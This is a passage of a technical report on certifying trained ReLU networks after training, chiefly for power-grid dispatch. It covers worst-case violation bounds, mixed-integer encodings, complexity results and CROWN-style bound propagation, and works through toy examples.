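# Verifying machine learning models after training: certified bounds on constraint violations and on stability

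## What it means to inspect a trained model as a finished product

Post-training verification computes guarantees about a machine learning model after its training has ended. Once engineers stop adjusting the model's parameters to data, it is a fixed mathematical function, and anyone who can read that function can try to calculate how badly it could behave anywhere within a stated range of conditions. If the calculation succeeds, it gives a proven numerical bound. For example, it might prove that a network that schedules power plants will never order a plant to exceed its maximum output by more than 2 megawatts (MW) when demand is between 60% and 100% of peak demand. Ordinary testing cannot provide this guarantee because it covers only the inputs someone tried.

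The methods come from mathematical optimisation, control theory and the formal verification of software. Power grids are a good place to see how they are used, because the limits on a grid are explicit numbers, the physics is known, and conventional software can compute the right answer for comparison, though slowly.

### The network and what it means to freeze it

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, studied networks that imitate a calculation called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that serve the demand without breaking any limit of the grid. The input $x$ is a list of loads, one for each place that draws power. The output $y$ is a list of generator settings. Between them lie $K$ hidden layers:

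$$\hat z_1 = W_1x+b_1,\qquad z_k=\max(\hat z_k,0),\qquad \hat z_{k+1}=W_{k+1}z_k+b_{k+1},\qquad y=W_{K+1}z_K+b_{K+1}$$

The matrices $W$ (weights) and vectors $b$ (biases) are the parameters. The maximum replaces each negative entry with zero and leaves positive entries unchanged. Engineers call this step a ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and each entry is a neuron. Everything else is multiplication and addition, so for any fixed set of active neurons (those with positive input), the whole network is a linear function. The network's graph therefore consists of flat pieces joined at kinks.

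A toy network with two neurons is enough to show most of what follows. Let $d$ be the load in MW, between 60 and 100, and let the network set one generator to

$$y(d)=30+\max(0,\,d-60)-3\max(0,\,d-85).$$

The setting climbs from 30 MW at $d=60$ to 55 MW at $d=85$, then falls to 25 MW at $d=100$.

Freezing a model means fixing the weights and everything else that affects its output. *Training Under Challenge* (2026), a paper about a different sort of certificate (one for how near training came to the best achievable result), lists other things that must stay fixed, including the architecture, the stored statistics in normalisation layers, the quantisation (the rounding of weights to fewer digits) and the numerical precision of the arithmetic. Two files with the same weights can be different models if they differ in any of these.

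### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate consists of a model, a domain, a constraint and a bound, together with the computation that proves the bound for that model on that domain.

The domain is the set of inputs over which the guarantee holds. Venzke and colleagues described theirs by linear inequalities, $Ax\le b$, which can express "every load lies between 60% and 100% of its maximum" as well as limits on combinations of loads. This domain covers the entire operating range. They point out that much earlier work certified only small neighbourhoods around single known inputs, such as one photograph and all slight alterations of it.

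The constraint is a limit on the model's output or on a quantity computed from it. A generator limit applies to the output directly. The flow on a transmission line is not in the output, so Venzke and colleagues computed it from the predicted generation and the load, using grid equations that assumed a fixed layout. The grid model was therefore part of what they certified.

Sometimes a verifier has no usable formula linking a network's output to the quantities that must stay within limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network. The first outputs generator settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to a conventional solver. Because that solver works by repeated approximation, the verifier had no closed-form expression for its results, and the researchers could certify only the generator limits. The second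 outputs the voltage at every point of the grid, from which line currents and power follow by algebra, so they could also check the line limits and all the voltage limits.

The bound is a limit on a single number, the worst-case violation. Write $c(x)$ for the constrained quantity when the input is $x$, $\bar c$ for its limit, and $\mathcal X$ for the domain. Then

$$\nu^\star=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \max\bigl(0,\;c(x)-\bar c\bigr).$$

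The inner maximum is the excess over the limit at one input, or zero if there is none. The outer maximum is the largest such value over the domain. If the quantity also has a lower limit $\underline c$, the inner maximum also includes the term $\underline c-c(x)$. If $\nu^\star=0$, the model satisfies the constraint everywhere in the domain.

### Testing from below, verification from above

Suppose the toy generator has a limit of 50 MW. A tester who tries loads of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 MW gets settings of 30, 40, 50, 45 and 25 MW, and so finds no violation. The worst-case violation is 5 MW, at a load of 85 MW, which the tester did not try.

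Nothing was wrong with the test, but testing only bounds $\nu^\star$ from below. Each tested input gives the true violation at that input, and the maximum over a few inputs can never exceed the maximum over all of them. More tests can raise this lower bound, but on a continuous domain no finite number of them can show that it has reached $\nu^\star$.

A verifier bounds the violation from above. For the toy network, the crudest way to do this is to bound each neuron separately. Over the domain, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 40 and the second's between 0 and 15, so $y$ cannot exceed $30+40-3\cdot0=70$. This certifies that the violation is at most 20 MW. The bound is valid but loose, because it combines the first neuron's highest output with an output of zero from the second, and no load produces both. Treating the neurons separately is an example of a relaxation, a simplified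 description that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. The slack in this relaxation makes the bound 15 MW higher than the true maximum violation.

Cutting the domain at 85 MW removes the slack. Below the cut the second neuron is always zero and the setting rises to 55. Above it both neurons are active, so $y=225-2d$, which is highest at the cut and again gives 55. The certified bound is now 5 MW, and the input $d=85$ attains it. In general

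$$\nu_{\text{sampled}}\ \le\ \nu^\star\ \le\ \nu_{\text{certified}},$$

and when the two ends meet, the answer is exact. Venzke and colleagues ran their optimisation until this happened in every case they reported. Had they stopped it early, the solver would have left them an upper bound and, if it had found a concrete input, a lower one.

When a certified bound is much larger than the sampled maximum, either the tests missed worse cases or the bound is loose, and a reader cannot tell which from the two figures alone. Venzke and colleagues found worst cases up to ten times the largest violation in their data. Their answers are exact, so the whole difference comes from cases the tests missed. Giraud and colleagues also report certified bounds above their test maxima, but they computed upper bounds on larger problems, so part of that difference may come from loose bounds.

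Testing is guaranteed to find the worst case only when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. The method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) relies on this, rounding every input to a grid of allowed values and then testing every combination. This is infeasible with hundreds of loads as inputs, since even 99 loads with ten values each give $10^{99}$ combinations.

Most verifiers do not compute $\nu^\star$ directly. The user supplies a threshold, asks whether the violation stays below it over the whole domain, and gets one of three verdicts. For the toy network and the crude method, "at most 25 MW" comes back proven, since 20 is less than 25. "At most 3 MW" comes back falsified as soon as someone produces the counterexample $d=85$. And "at most 10 MW" may come back unknown, although it is true: the crude bound of 20 is too high to prove it, and there is no counterexample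 to find. (The result tables of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) use the label UNSAT, short for "unsatisfiable", for a proven property: no input satisfies the description of a counterexample.)

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. The crude method is sound but incomplete. A verifier may return "unknown" because it is incomplete or because it reached a time limit, and this result doesn't indicate whether the model is safe or unsafe.

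Giraud and colleagues turn the verifier's verdicts into a number by running it inside a binary search. They keep a lower and an upper value and test the threshold halfway between them. A proof moves the upper value down to the threshold, and a counterexample moves the lower value up to the violation found. After a timeout they also raise the lower value so that the search can continue, but it is then no longer proven. They report the upper value, which remains proven.

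### How far the comparison with products goes

Manufacturing has long had routines for inspecting finished products. In type testing, a firm sends a few specimens of a new circuit breaker to a laboratory, and a pass covers every breaker of that design. In acceptance sampling, a buyer of ten thousand bolts measures a few hundred drawn at random and accepts or rejects the lot based on the number of defective bolts. Both routines use tolerances, since no bolt is exactly 10 millimetres thick, and both are more credible when the inspector does not work for the maker.

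A certificate resembles a type test with a tolerance. The bound $\nu_{\text{certified}}$ is a proven limit on the model's deviation, and the buyer decides how much deviation is acceptable. The verdict applies to every copy of the model.

Someone other than the designer can also inspect a trained model, as in a factory. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a procedure for image classifiers. The designer trains the model and hands it to an auditor, who checks it against a list of specifications, for example that the classification of a face must not change while the head turns by less than 30 degrees. The auditor returns the model to the designer if it fails, and otherwise sends it to the user with a spec sheet stating the verified range. The user checks that each new image falls within that range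 before relying on the model's answer.

An inspector can check software without trusting its maker. *BlockCert* (2025) refers to an older idea from programming languages, proof-carrying code, in which the producer ships a program with a machine-checkable proof and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. A certificate for a neural network could work the same way if the recipient has the weights and a separate program can check the proof.

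A verifier, though, does not have to be kept separate from training as a test set does. A test set loses its value once the model has been trained on it, but if the verifier is sound, its bound holds however the model was trained. Giraud and colleagues use this by putting the verifier's bounds into the training objective, so that the network learns to have a small certified violation.

The comparison fails for acceptance sampling. Inspectors test a sample of bolts to estimate how many are bad, because bolts differ from one another. Copies of a frozen model are identical, so inspecting a second copy adds no information as long as it runs with the same arithmetic. The tester samples inputs instead. Giraud and colleagues held back 5,000 load scenarios for testing. If all 5,000 had passed, the usual statistical argument would give 95% confidence that at most about 0.06% of scenarios drawn in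 the same way violate the limit, because if a larger share $p$ did, the chance of all 5,000 passing, $(1-p)^{5000}$, would be below 5%. But this result would not limit the size of those violations, and it would not cover scenarios drawn differently.

The product analogy misleads most on that last condition. One bad bolt in ten thousand is a random event, and an engineer can guard against it with a second bolt. A model's failures are systematic. The same load pattern produces the same violation on every copy, so a backup copy fails together with the original. How often the violation occurs depends on how often the grid operates in that part of the domain, and a heat wave may keep it there for a week. Someone who wants to cause the violation can also search for an input that produces it. A worst-case figure therefore deserves more weight for a model than for a bolt.

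A model also becomes a different model when its weights change slightly, whereas a product remains the same product after a small repair. Retraining on last month's data changes the weights, as does rounding them to fit a cheaper chip, and the old certificate then no longer refers to the model in use. A certificate can lapse even if the model is unchanged. For example, if the operator takes a transmission line out of service, the equations for the line flows change, and so does the constraint. Official product approval has its own rules about modifications, which are discussed later.

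### The 2022 case for performance certificates

The argument that grid operators should demand such certificates reached a wide professional audience through *Machine Learning in Power Systems* (Chatzivasileiadis, Venzke and colleagues, 2022), a feature in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine. The article begins with the speed of neural networks, which can assess thousands of scenarios at once, while conventional tools can assess only a few. It proposes using the networks only to screen scenarios. Conventional software would then study the few critical ones in detail, and the human operator would remain responsible for the decision.

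They argued that even this role requires trust, which test scores do not justify. Researchers had been judging networks "purely statistically", hoping that a large random sample would capture the behaviour between the sampled points. But a network may score 99% on a test set that leaves out the critical cases. Enlarging the set takes increasing effort and never gives certainty.

Instead of the score, the article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine offered two kinds of guarantee. For a network that sorts operating points into safe and unsafe, the inspector starts from a point known to be safe and solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest input at which the network's classification changes. Every input closer than that gets the same classification. In the article's example, the network answers "safe" for every load up to 300 MW, as long as the first generator produces at most 200 MW and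 the second at most 100 MW. For a network that proposes generator settings, the guarantee is the worst-case violation defined above. The article mentions tolerances for this case, with breaches of no more than 1% of a limit and costs no more than 1% above the optimum. It predicted that neural networks will enter safety-critical use when operators have such certificates and are satisfied with them.

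The case for certificates is strongest when a network screens scenarios, because a dangerous scenario that the network labels safe never reaches the conventional software. Certificates seem unnecessary when the network proposes a single operating point and conventional software checks it, since a bad proposal then only wastes time.

The region certificate proves less than screening requires. It shows that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, but that answer can be wrong. The paper partly addresses this by running a conventional assessment at the point where the network's answer changes. If the network has misplaced the boundary, the point is added to the training data and the network is retrained. This still checks only individual points on the boundary. The worst-case violation does not have this weakness, because it is measured against the generator and line limits that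 the operator cares about.

Like the feature, an article in IEEE Electrification Magazine (2022) made a case for guarantees. It warned that a machine learning failure in a control room can immediately cause a catastrophe, and concluded that the industry needs a performance guarantee. Both pieces argue about what operators ought to require, and neither is evidence that certificates change what operators do.

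### Words with more than one meaning

The term "black box" causes the most confusion. Giraud and colleagues refer to the "black-box nature" of neural networks, meaning that no human can interpret a network by looking at it, even though the verifier they describe reads every weight. The 2022 magazine feature uses the phrase in the same way when it describes a network with certified regions as "no longer a black box". In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) use "black-box" for access that only lets the inspector submit queries, as opposed to white-box access, which shows the inspector the full model. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use "black-box verification" to mean that developers and testers work separately.

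From here on, this report replaces the phrase with two plainer terms, weight access and query access. An inspector with weight access can read the model's architecture and parameters, while one with query access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Every upper bound computed so far needed weight access. The toy network looks harmless if an inspector queries it only at loads of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 MW, and ruling out a peak between those loads from queries alone requires a further assumption about the model.

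The meanings of "audit" and "certify" vary as much. For Bharadhwaj and colleagues, auditing means finding out before deployment when and how a model is likely to fail. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, distinguish the two terms by access to the training data. An auditor has the data, while a certifier has to check a cryptographic proof without seeing the data. The worst-case violation would fit this distinction poorly, since its formula contains no training data. In aviation and similar industries, certification is an authority's decision. Below, "certify" means to prove a bound for a named model on a named domain, "approval" means an authority's decision, and "audit" appears only where a cited work uses it.

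Later sections distinguish three meanings of "stability". Prediction stability means that a small change to the input changes the output by at most a stated amount. Closed-loop stability means that a physical system controlled by the model returns to its intended state after a disturbance. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, uses the term in this sense. Algorithmic stability means that removing one training example rarely changes the resulting model's predictions much. It is a property of the training procedure, so an inspector cannot determine it from one set of frozen weights.

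## Computing the exact worst-case violation by mixed-integer optimisation

The toy generator network was easy to analyse after cutting the load range at 85 MW, because the network is linear on each side. The same idea works for larger networks, but their cuts can't be found by inspection. The networks that Venzke and colleagues trained have three hidden layers of 50 neurons. If each of the 150 neurons can be active or inactive, there are $2^{150}$ combinations, or about $10^{45}$. Mixed-integer linear programming lets standard software search these combinations without checking every one.

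A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle very large linear programs quickly. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. In the MILP for a ReLU network, these variables are binary, and each indicates whether one neuron is active.

### Four inequalities for each neuron

Take a neuron with input $\hat z$ and output $z=\max(\hat z,0)$, and suppose that $\hat z$ always lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$. Let $r$ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four inequalities then tie the output to the input:

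$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\le u\,r,\qquad z\le \hat z-\ell\,(1-r).$$

If $r=0$, the third inequality becomes $z\le 0$, which together with the first forces $z=0$. The second then requires $\hat z\le 0$, the condition for an inactive neuron, and the fourth reduces to the known bound $\hat z\ge\ell$. If $r=1$, the fourth becomes $z\le\hat z$, which together with the second forces $z=\hat z$. The first then requires $\hat z\ge 0$, and the third reduces to the known bound $\hat z\le u$. So the inequalities allow exactly the input-output pairs that the neuron can produce. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove this case by case in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and Venzke and colleagues took the encoding from them.

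The rest of the network is already linear, so it goes into the program unchanged. The domain must also be defined by linear inequalities, and the constrained quantity must depend linearly on the network's input and output. A generator limit meets this condition directly. Line flows meet it because Venzke and colleagues used "DC" optimal power flow, a simplified grid model in which flows are linear in generation and load. The program then maximises the excess over the limit. If there are many limits, the inspector can solve one program for each and keep the largest answer or, as Venzke and colleagues did, encode the choice among them with more integer variables.

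### A two-neuron example by hand

Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, let the network be

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-0.5),$$

and let the limit on its output be 0.4. Tests at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 give outputs of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the tester finds no violation.

The first neuron's input is $x$ itself, which is never negative here. That neuron is always active, its output is simply $x$, and it needs no binary variable. The second neuron's input, $x-0.5$, runs from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, so the neuron can switch. With $\ell=-0.5$ and $u=0.5$, the program is to maximise $x-2z-0.4$ subject to

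$$0\le x\le 1,\quad z\ge 0,\quad z\ge x-0.5,\quad z\le 0.5\,r,\quad z\le x-0.5\,r,\quad r\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $r=0$, the inequalities give $z=0$ and $x\le 0.5$, so the quantity to maximise is $x-0.4$, which reaches 0.1 at $x=0.5$. With $r=1$, they give $z=x-0.5$ and $x\ge 0.5$, so the quantity becomes $0.6-x$, which also reaches 0.1 at $x=0.5$. The worst-case violation is therefore exactly 0.1. The optimisation also returns the input that causes it, so anyone can check the violation by computing $f(0.5)=0.5$.

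The bounds $\ell$ and $u$ had no visible effect on this calculation, but they strongly affect how much work a solver has to do. A solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program called its relaxation. Suppose the inspector wants the minimum of $f$, which is 0 and occurs at both ends of the domain. When $r$ can be a fraction, adding the two upper limits on $z$ gives $2z\le x$, so $x-2z$ cannot fall below 0 and the relaxation is already exact. If the bounds are instead $-10$ and $10$, which are also valid, the same addition gives $2z\le x+9.5$, and the relaxed minimum drops to $-9.5$. Trying both values of $r$ still gives the right answer, but in a network with many neurons, such loose bounds force the solver to examine many more cases.

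Bounds that are too narrow do more harm, because they remove real inputs from the search. With $u=0.3$ in the example, no value of $r$ is compatible with an $x$ above 0.8, so the search would miss a violation at 0.9. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, an earlier paper on networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) therefore ask for bounds that are as tight as possible without ever restricting the neuron.

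Even with the best bounds, the four inequalities are not always the tightest description of a neuron, because they use only the range of $\hat z$ and not the ranges of the individual inputs whose weighted sum usually forms it. Vidal and Ferry describe an alternative that splits each input into one part for the active case and one for the inactive case. This gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, but it adds variables in proportion to the number of inputs and can be slower in practice.

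### Stopping before the answer is exact

A MILP solver splits the problem into cases by fixing a binary variable at 0 and then at 1. It computes an upper bound on the violation in each case and discards any case whose bound is no higher than the largest violation found so far at an actual input. As it runs, the solver also tracks an upper bound on the violation across all the cases it has not yet settled or discarded. The difference between this bound and the largest violation found is the optimality gap, which solvers often report as a percentage.

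Suppose a solver has finished the case $r=0$ in the two-neuron example and stops there. It holds the input $x=0.5$, with a violation of 0.1. If it has bounded the open case only by treating the neurons separately, it knows that the first neuron's output is at most 1 and the second's at least 0, so $f\le 1$ and the violation is at most 0.6. The worst case then provably lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Finishing the case $r=1$ lowers the upper figure to 0.1 and closes the gap. (A real solver would bound the open case with the relaxed linear program, which is exact in an example this small.)

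An inspector who only needs to know whether the worst-case violation exceeds a given tolerance can stop the solver once its lower and upper bounds on that violation are both above or both below the tolerance.

### Comparing the network with the true optimum

The violation measures how far the network's output falls outside fixed limits. An operator may also want to know how much more the network's schedule costs than the cheapest one, or how far its settings are from the optimal settings. These comparisons depend on the solution of another optimisation problem, so the program has two levels. The upper level searches for the load that gives the largest difference, and the lower level finds the optimum for each load.

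Venzke and colleagues turned this into a single program by replacing the lower level with its optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a linear problem, a point satisfies them if and only if it is optimal. As a small illustration, let a cheap plant supply up to 0.5 of a load $x$ and let an expensive plant supply at least the rest, $y$. The task is to minimise $y$ subject to $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x-0.5$. The KKT conditions attach a non-negative multiplier to each inequality and require

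$$\mu_1+\mu_2=1,\qquad \mu_1\,y=0,\qquad \mu_2\,(y-x+0.5)=0.$$

At $x=0.8$ the optimum is $y=0.3$, and the conditions hold with $\mu_1=0$ and $\mu_2=1$. If instead $y=0.6$, both inequalities hold strictly, so the two product conditions hold only if both multipliers are zero. The multipliers then cannot add up to 1, so $y=0.6$ fails the conditions.

The products are not linear, but each one only requires one of its two factors to be zero. A binary variable can indicate which factor is zero, combined with a constant large enough never to restrict the other. Each limit in the grid model therefore adds a binary variable to those for the neurons. Venzke and colleagues set the constants to $10^5$ and checked afterwards that they had not restricted the solution found. That check is sensible but does not fully prove that the solution is the worst case, since constants that are too small could also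 have excluded a worse input elsewhere.

*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the cost comparison does not need the optimality conditions. An optimisation proxy is a model that imitates an optimisation problem, as these networks do. The paper's program maximises the network's cost minus the cost of $y$, where $y$ may be any setting that respects the limits. If $y$ were not the cheapest such setting, swapping in a cheaper one would increase the difference, so the maximum always uses the true optimum. This removes the multipliers and their binary variables. The method also works for problems where the KKT conditions do not guarantee an optimum, such as choosing which items to pack in a knapsack.

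The shortcut fails for the distance between settings, which still requires the optimality conditions. If the network correctly predicts $y=0.3$ at $x=0.8$, the setting $y=0.8$ also satisfies both inequalities, so the program would return an error of at least 0.5 although the true error is zero.

Chen and colleagues assume that the network's schedules respect all limits, and their proxies include a repair step for this purpose. The networks of Venzke and colleagues have no such step and sometimes produce a schedule that costs less than the cheapest legal one because it breaks a limit. A small cost gap therefore means little for such a network without a bound on its violations.

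*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues against using worst-case verification to decide which proxies to adopt, because it takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic, with worst cases often orders of magnitude worse than the average. This objection has some merit for costs, since an operator can absorb a rare overspend, but much less for line limits, where a single large overload can do damage.

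### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether some input satisfies given linear conditions while the network's output satisfies others, for example whether some permitted load leads to an excessive generator setting. NP-completeness means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also give a fast way to solve many other hard problems. No such method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

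The argument rebuilds a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Let each network input be 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron is enough to evaluate a clause with entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$:

$$1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr).$$

This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. A "not" is $1-q$. If the network sums the results for $n$ clauses, its output reaches $n$ only when every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

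A network's inputs are continuous, however, so the construction must rule out values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon$, and required the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. But an input of 0.5 gives 0, which meets this requirement. Requiring the result to equal $\varepsilon$ would work, since only inputs of 0 and 1 give that value. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in this part of the proof, so the claim stands.

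Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that answers are easy to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but had not shown that a suitable input can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every neuron, which is the information the binary variables hold, and this leaves a linear program to solve. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Limiting the number of layers is not enough, because the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

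### Neurons that cannot switch

The problem is hard in the worst case, but not for every network. The difficulty depends on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the domain. If the bounds show that a neuron's input $\hat z$ is never negative, its output equals $\hat z$. If they show that $\hat z$ is never positive, its output is zero. In both cases the neuron no longer needs a binary variable, and removing each variable halves the number of combinations.

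Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers, where the domain was a small neighbourhood of one test image. They compared two handwritten-digit classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLU neurons each, but were trained differently. In one, an average of 121 neurons could switch and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In the other, an average of 546 could switch and verification took 136 seconds. Part of the difference arose because the verifier could also rule out more of the wrong digits in advance for the first network. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLU neurons, of which about 1,900 could switch, and the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images.

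Tighter bounds prove more neurons stable. Interval arithmetic, the crude method already used on the toy generator network, takes the least computation. In the two-neuron example it places $f$ between $-1$ and 1. If a later neuron computed $\max(0,f+0.2)$, interval arithmetic would place its input between $-0.8$ and 1.2, and the neuron would need a binary variable. The relaxed linear program places $f$ between 0 and 0.5, so the input is at least 0.2 and the neuron is always active. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for the neurons it does not prove stable. Venzke and colleagues also solve a MILP for each neuron's bounds. The solver can stop early, because the upper bound it has reached by then is still valid.

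The size of the input domain also affects solving time. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the neighbourhood they were verifying, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. They also found that fewer neurons are provably stable as the neighbourhood grows. Both results suggest that certifying a grid network over its whole operating range is harder than certifying a classifier of the same size around one image.

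Sparse weights make the program smaller and avoid the tiny coefficients that cause numerical trouble. In a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The average solve time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error rose from 4.18% to 4.22%. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights cut the time to 22 seconds but raised the test error to 4.93%. A certificate computed after such pruning covers only the pruned network. Venzke and colleagues avoided this problem by removing 80% of the weights during training, so the trained network was already sparse when they certified it.

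They also weakened their guarantee by fixing every neuron that had stayed in one state on all their training and test data, without proving that it could not switch. On average, this fixed 56.5% of the neurons and left about 65 of the 150 free. But a neuron that never switched in 100,000 samples may still switch elsewhere in the domain. If one does, fixing its binary variable excludes those inputs from the search, and the computed maximum may be too low. The violations they found are still real, because each occurs at a specific load that anyone can feed to the network. But they have proven that no larger violation exists only if the fixed neurons cannot switch anywhere in the domain. Tjeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using bounds that prove a neuron cannot switch.

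According to Vidal and Ferry, exact MILP formulations reach their limits at networks with a few thousand ReLU neurons. Tjeng and colleagues' largest network has 107,496 neurons, which is consistent with this limit because all but about 1,900 of them were provably stable around each image. For larger networks with fewer stable neurons, verifiers use faster approximate bounds.

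## Bound propagation and branch-and-bound for larger networks

Bound propagation carries a description of all possible values through the network layer by layer, which gives a bound without solving an optimisation problem. The bound is valid but often loose. Branch-and-bound then tightens it by splitting the problem into cases, as a MILP solver does, but with much less computation per case. The verifier α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-CROWN") combines the two techniques. It grew out of a series of methods: CROWN, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GenBaB.

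### From intervals to lines

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which is sound but incomplete and computes a separate range for each neuron. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, $f(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-0.5)$, the input $x$ is between 0 and 1 and the output has a limit of 0.4. Interval arithmetic gives $f\le 1$, and so a violation of at most 0.6, while the largest actual violation is 0.1. The bound is loose because the separate ranges ignore that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

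CROWN, which dates from 2018, preserves that dependence by using lines instead of ranges. If a neuron's input $\hat z$ lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$, its output lies between two lines:

$$a\,\hat z\;\le\;\max(0,\hat z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(\hat z-\ell),\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $a$ between 0 and 1 keeps it below the graph. A neuron that cannot switch is already linear, so it needs no approximation.

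The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how the verifier combines these lines by working backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. It then writes each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that bounds the network's output from above throughout the domain. Over a box of inputs, this function's maximum is easy to compute because it occurs with each input at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit otherwise.

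In the two-neuron network, the second neuron has weight $-2$, so an upper bound on $f$ uses the lower line:

$$f(x)\;\le\;x-2a(x-0.5)\;=\;(1-2a)\,x+a.$$

This equals $a$ at $x=0$ and $1-a$ at $x=1$, so the bound is the larger of the two. With $a=0$ or $a=1$ the bound is 1, the same as interval arithmetic gives. With $a=0.5$ it is 0.5, which is exact, and the certified violation drops from 0.6 to 0.1. For a lower bound on $f$, the verifier uses the second neuron's upper line, $0.5x$, and gets $f\ge 0$. This is also exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives only $f\ge-1$.

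CROWN takes a domain and a range $[\ell,u]$ for each neuron, and returns linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over that domain. The ranges can come from the same backward calculation, with each hidden neuron treated as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The method is sound for any permitted slopes, but incomplete.

### Optimising the slopes

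CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. A common rule is $a=1$ if $u$ is larger than $-\ell$ and $a=0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. In the two-neuron example, $u$ and $-\ell$ are both 0.5, and either value of $a$ gives the poor bound of 1.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. At $a=0.2$ the bound on $f$ is 0.8, and raising $a$ lowers it until it reaches 0.5. The verifier can stop at any time, since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes that determine the ranges of the hidden neurons. It takes the same information as CROWN and returns bounds of the same kind, usually tighter ones.

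It is still incomplete, because the upper line has no adjustable slope. Consider

$$h(x)=\max(0,x-0.25)-\max(0,x-0.75),\qquad 0\le x\le 1,$$

which rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. The first neuron's upper line is $0.75x$, so $h(x)\le 0.75x-a(x-0.75)$. This is $0.75a$ at $x=0$ and $0.75-0.25a$ at $x=1$. The best slope is $a=0.75$, which gives 0.5625. No choice of slope can prove that $h$ stays below 0.55, although it does.

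### Why the gaps grow with depth

Suppose a deeper network applies $2f$ several times in a row, once per block. Since $2f$ maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself, the true output stays between 0 and 1 however many blocks there are. Interval arithmetic places the first block's output between $-2$ and 2, the second's between $-6$ and 4, and the third's between $-14$ and 8. Each block after the first starts from a range that is already too wide, and its weights of 2 and $-4$ widen it further. From the second block on, the first neuron in each block also appears able to switch, although its true input is never negative.

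The same effect occurs with linear bounds, but more slowly. With every free slope set to 1, they place the first block's output between 0 and 2 and the second's between $-2$ and 2. The second range is looser because the lines around a neuron depend on the neuron's input range. At $\hat z=0$, the upper line lies $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$ above the true output, and this distance doubles if $\ell$ and $u$ double. Looseness in one layer's bounds therefore makes the approximation looser in the next.

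Slopes of 0.5 happen to give the exact range from 0 to 1 in every block of this network. In most networks, some gap remains after optimisation, as it does for $h$, and later layers enlarge it. Better slopes can delay this growth, but a verifier must split the problem to close the gap.

### Splitting the inputs

The simplest split cuts the domain, as with the toy generator network at 85 MW. Cutting the two-neuron example at $x=0.5$ leaves one linear function on each side, both with a maximum of 0.5, so the verifier gets the exact bound without needing a good slope.

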